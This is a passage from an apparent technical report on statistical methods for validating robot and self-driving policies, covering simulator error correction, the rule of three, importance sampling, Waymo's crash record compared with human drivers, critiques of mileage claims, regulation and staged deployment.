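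Eight policies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If the observed r is 0.9, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.98. With 16 points, the number of method and task combinations in *H2RBench* (2026), it would run from about 0.73 to 0.97. This interval is still too narrow if several points share a method or a task, because those points are not independent.

Learned simulators also tend to be too easy. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that simulated and real scores correlated strongly on four tasks, but the simulated scores were slightly higher. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found the same tendency in both learned simulators it compared, although it had only five real runs per policy and task. A network trained mostly on ordinary scenes may also predict the effects of a disturbance poorly. The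 four-task comparison used starting positions from the range the simulator was trained on, so its results don't show whether this happens.

These figures all come from robot arms. For driving, *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes simulated traffic that reproduces real crash rates, types and severities. This is evidence that the simulated drivers behave realistically as a group, but it doesn't show that a particular driverless car would crash as often on the road as in the simulator. That is harder to check because real crashes are so rare.

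A simulation that matches the real robot on ordinary tasks is not guaranteed to match it under attack. The best evidence on whether the two match under attack is still an experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which a real walking robot lost its balance at the same size of orientation error as its simulated copy. The experiment covered one controller and one kind of attack.

### Using real trials to correct a simulator

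A simulator that is wrong in a consistent way can still save real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim that measures the simulator's error and subtracts it:

1. Draw a large random sample of situations, such as objects and starting positions, and run the policy on all of them in simulation.
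2. Pick some of these situations at random and run the real robot in them too.
3. Calculate the average simulated score over the whole sample, then add the average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 70% of the paired situations in reality and 80% in simulation, and the simulated average over the whole sample is 78%. The estimate of real success is then 78% minus the 10-point gap, or 68%. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid for small samples, however poor the simulator is.

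A poor simulator doesn't make the estimate wrong, but it does make it useless. If real and simulated scores both have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of their difference is

σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r).

This is smaller than σ², the variance of the real scores alone, only if the correlation r is above 0.5. Below that, the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

The experiments on a real Franka arm fit this rule. Each used 60 paired trials.

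| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest of the four | −0.05 | None |

Leaving out one starting position eliminated the correlation for π0. The simulator evidently predicted that this position would be hard, but not which objects would cause trouble in the other positions.

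This also explains why some correlations reach 0.9 while others are much lower. *WorldComposer* compared success rates across policies and tasks, where a strong policy on an easy task scores far above a weak policy on a hard one. SureSim needs to predict how one policy will do in one situation. Chance matters much more there, because a robot can succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same start. A developer who wants to approve a single policy should ask for the correlation within that policy's own trials.

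SureSim estimates average success in situations like those in the sample. It does not estimate a worst case, and its estimate is not guaranteed to hold if the robot later encounters different objects.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a robot has a failure probability of p per trial, and it completes n independent trials without failing. The chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

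(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 30 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a warehouse robot that picks up 1,000 objects a day would still drop about one a day.

In the left-turn tests by Fan and colleagues, an ordinary PPO agent completed all 200 undisturbed episodes. By the rule, its true failure rate could still be 1.5%, or about one failure in every 67 turns.

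Shi and colleagues' walking robot did not fall in 1,000 trials of random pushes, so its chance of falling under such pushes is probably below 0.3%. This upper bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. A learned attacker with the same force limit made the robot fall every time.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a fleet would need

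3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

Any death during the test raises the requirement. The table extends the calculation, treating deaths as independent events.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for the same claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
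| 3 | 711 million |

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would support the claim that the injury rate is below the human rate.

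Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't prove a car is safe by test driving alone before they release it. Ladkin (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, had made the same argument about aerospace systems almost 25 years earlier.

### Making rare events common

A tester can save most of those miles by making dangerous events happen more often and then correcting for it. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Let p(x) be the probability of a traffic situation x on real roads and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate is

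(1/n) · Σ [crash in test i] · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where the bracket is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. A crash in a situation that the test made 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a crash.

For example, suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one trip in 100,000 and causes a crash one time in ten. In ordinary traffic, the tester would see one crash per million trips and would need 100 million trips to see 100 crashes. If the tester makes the cut-in happen on every tenth trip, 10,000 trips produce about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0001/10,000, or one in a million, the same as in ordinary traffic.

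Real traffic involves many vehicles over many seconds, and changing everything at once would make the weights useless. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) therefore changed natural traffic sparingly in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. The other vehicles drive normally most of the time and learn when to make a hostile manoeuvre and which one to make.

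A follow-up study appeared in *Nature* in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the researchers removed the long uneventful stretches from the driving data and trained the background traffic on what remained, such as another driver running a red light. A network trained on ordinary traffic would hardly ever see a crash. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe the same idea as cutting the uncritical moments out of each recorded sequence and joining the critical ones.

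The researchers then drove real automated cars among virtual vehicles on two test tracks in Michigan. The university reports that the method can cut the required test miles by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, while its headline gives a factor of 1,000 for time and cost. Since the other vehicles existed only in software, the test provides little evidence about whether the cars' cameras would detect real ones.

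The accuracy of the calculation depends on the traffic model that supplies p(x). If real drivers cut in three times as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate from cut-ins is three times the estimate. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* warns that people may drive differently around automated cars, which recordings of ordinary traffic would not show.

The test traffic must also include every kind of situation in which the car crashes. Testers use a *surrogate model*, a simple stand-in for the car, to choose the hostile manoeuvres. Yang and colleagues point out that if the real car has a weakness the surrogate lacks, the test will rarely trigger it and may underestimate the crash rate. They reduce this risk by combining several surrogates and adjusting the mix as results come in.

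In the cut-in example, suppose the car also fails to see a certain kind of trailer, and the tester has left trailers at their natural frequency. In most tests of 10,000 trips, no such trailer appears and the estimate stays at one in a million. If one appears and the car hits it, that crash has a weight of about 1 and raises the estimate roughly a hundredfold. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* reports that such variance can make importance sampling severely inefficient in complex scenes.

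Importance sampling complements the attacks described in earlier sections. A learned attacker can find a sequence of events that makes the agent fail, but the search doesn't measure how often that sequence occurs. Shi and colleagues left that question open for their walking robot. With a good model of natural disturbances, a tester could answer it by weighting each failure according to its real probability.

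### Waymo's record on the road

Data from real roads do not depend on the accuracy of a simulator. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same places. The comparison excludes motorways and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
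|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain this difference. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

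An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers judged whether an ordinary person would have reported each crash to the police. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. They also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

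It is still unclear how Waymo's rate of fatal crashes compares with that of human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would barely support the claim that Waymo does no worse. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and instead counts deaths together with serious injuries.

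Waymo's crash record also reflects the whole system. Besides the learned driving model, its cars have an onboard checker and can request information from remote staff. The crash figures show that this combination works well where it operates, but not how robust the learned model would be on its own or how another company's car would perform.

### Updates, baselines and new cities

Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, doubts how far such figures can predict the future. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), he argues that any software update, which may come weekly, could invalidate earlier experience, as could any change in where or how the cars operate.

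Waymo's fleet had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and drove about 100 million more in the next six months, or 3.9 million a week. Over a week's mileage, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo, at its average rate, about 3, so a week is enough to notice if a new version has become as dangerous as a human driver by that measure. For serious injuries, a week without any would only put an upper limit of 0.77 per million miles on the rate, well above the human rate of 0.21. Lowering that limit to 0.21 would take about 14 million miles without a serious injury, or nearly four weeks with the same software.

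A smaller company would have to wait much longer. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week would need almost three years without a serious injury to reach the same limit.

Koopman also argues that human crash rates vary widely and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison. Waymo's injury crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 1.95. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. Comparing the Phoenix cars with San Francisco's drivers would raise the Phoenix figure to 92%.

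Adjusting for unreported crashes has a smaller effect. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the overall reduction would still be about 74%.

The comparison is weaker for places where the cars have driven little. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo notes that none of its current cities gets much snow, so its record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow.

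An average can also hide what Koopman calls risk hot spots. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines a country where driverless cars cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing. He argues that few people would accept this, and proposes that cars be required to do several things at once, such as obey traffic rules and avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people.

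This objection matters especially for learned policies. Every car in a fleet may run the same network, so a situation that makes one car fail can make all of them fail. A situation too rare to affect the average this year could cause a cluster of crashes when a new road layout makes it common.

### The developer's reply

Waymo answers several of these points. It says combining software versions is normal in research on car safety, where studies often pool several manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic braking. Recent miles also make up a larger share of the total because the fleet has grown. By the figures above, 37% of its driverless miles date from the first half of 2026.

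Critics also point out that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the benefit.

Waymo evaluates each new version against set criteria before release to decide whether it is safe enough, rather than relying on the crash record. It defends this process in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, with evidence for each step. Waymo then uses road data to check whether the process has worked.

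This division is sensible, and the low crash rate is good evidence that past release decisions were sound. Outsiders can download the crash counts and repeat the comparison. But the next release has to be judged on its safety case, and for that they would need to know which disturbances the developer tested and how hard it searched for failures.

### Does simulated mileage count?

In an interview by 肖 (2026), *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, criticises claims that a company's cars have driven 10 billion or more simulated miles without an accident. He says such a figure means nothing unless the company relates it to real driving and states the weather, the roads and the vehicle's configuration.

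His deeper objection is that nobody has a *coverage criterion* for automated driving, meaning a way to show that the tests include every possible kind of dangerous situation. Engineers have these criteria for conventional software, such as whether the tests have run every line of a program. Running every line of a driving network's code shows almost nothing, because the network's behaviour depends on millions of learned weights and an endless variety of scenes.

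Sifakis suggests breaking the task into about 15 manoeuvres and verifying each one, but says combinations of them are harder to verify. Fifteen manoeuvres give 225 sequences of two and about 760,000 sequences of five, not counting what other road users do. Sifakis has an interest in this approach because he advises Caocao Mobility, a ride-hailing company that is following it for picking up and dropping off passengers.

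Mileage alone is poor evidence. Ten billion simulated miles on quiet roads could include fewer dangerous moments than a few thousand miles of well-designed hostile traffic. Testing on surrogates that lack the real car's weaknesses also leaves a gap in coverage, and running more tests doesn't fix it.

A test can be informative without covering every possible situation. A random sample of real driving can put an upper limit on the estimated average crash rate even without a list of every danger. Simulated miles can also contribute to this estimate if matching real-world tests measure the simulator's error, but they can't support claims about situations absent from both the simulator and the real sample.

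Coverage can be partially measured. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects test cases from a very large study of natural driving so that they resemble ordinary traffic and include high-risk corner cases. This can show that a test set neglects some situations, but only ones that drivers have already encountered.

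### What the rules ask for

In the United States, companies must report driverless crashes to the road safety regulator, but IIHS notes they don't have to report how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other companies. It says the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Recalls are another safeguard, but they depend on someone identifying a specific defect. Koopman points out that a car with a high crash rate but no identifiable cause would not be recalled. This can easily happen with a weakness in a learned policy, since there may be no faulty part or line of code to identify.

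China is writing more detailed rules. According to 肖, the country issued GB 44721-2026, a mandatory national standard for automated driving, in August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. A draft revision of the road traffic law would make manufacturers and importers responsible for traffic violations that occur while the automated system is active. Sifakis expects China's approach to slow development but to be an advantage in the long run.

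Developers also consult documents such as ISO 21448 (the safety of a vehicle's intended functions), UL 4600 (the evaluation of autonomous products) and Article 15 of the EU AI Act (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity). For a learned policy, it matters how any such rule defines a robustness test. Unless the rule specifies the threat model, the size of the disturbances and how thoroughly to search for failures, a developer could meet it by testing with random noise, which is a far weaker test than a learned attacker.

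### Releasing in stages

No amount of testing before release can rule out the rarest failures, so a careful developer expands use in stages to limit the harm an undiscovered weakness could do. Driving systems usually move from simulation to a closed track, then to public roads with a safety driver, a small driverless fleet and finally a larger one. Robots can similarly move from a work cell with no people in it to a workspace with trained staff, and then to one with the public.

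Each stage should be only modestly larger than the last. By the rule of three, a fleet that drives n miles without a serious crash could still have a true serious-crash rate as high as 3/n per mile. Over the next m miles, it could then have up to 3m/n serious crashes on average, which is 3 if the next stage is as long as the last and 30 if it is ten times as long.

Experience with robotaxis also suggests caution. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects new problems with every tenfold increase in fleet size. Ten cars can do well by driving down the road without hitting anything, but a fleet of a hundred will start to encounter wet concrete, towed vehicles and utility poles in the middle of the street.

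Developers should decide in advance what would make them stop. Suppose a new fleet has two serious crashes in its first million miles. If it crashed at the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, the chance of two or more would be about 2%, so the developer should pause or return to the previous software while it investigates. Near misses, hard braking and interventions by remote staff give earlier warnings. Engineers should also replay these events in the simulator. If the simulated car behaves differently from the real one, the simulator has an error too.

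Developers need to test a policy again after each update because, as Corsi and colleagues found, its weaknesses can move during training. Replaying old failures shows whether the developer has fixed them, but finding new ones requires a new search. The table lists which tests to repeat, based on the weaknesses described in earlier sections.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The network's weights | Undisturbed performance, all saved failures, and a new search with freshly trained attackers |
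| A camera or other sensor | Paired simulator and real trials, and attacks with budgets based on the new sensor's errors |
| An input filter or safety rule | A run without an attack, and attacks designed with knowledge of the filter |
| The city, building or task | Tests on places left out of training, with a human comparison from the new location |
| The simulator | Paired trials, before anyone relies on its scores again |

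Running the old and new versions in the same situations also shows where they differ. Even if both succeed in 960 of 1,000 simulated situations, the new version may fail in 30 that the old one handled. Those 30 cases deserve attention before release, particularly if they have something in common.
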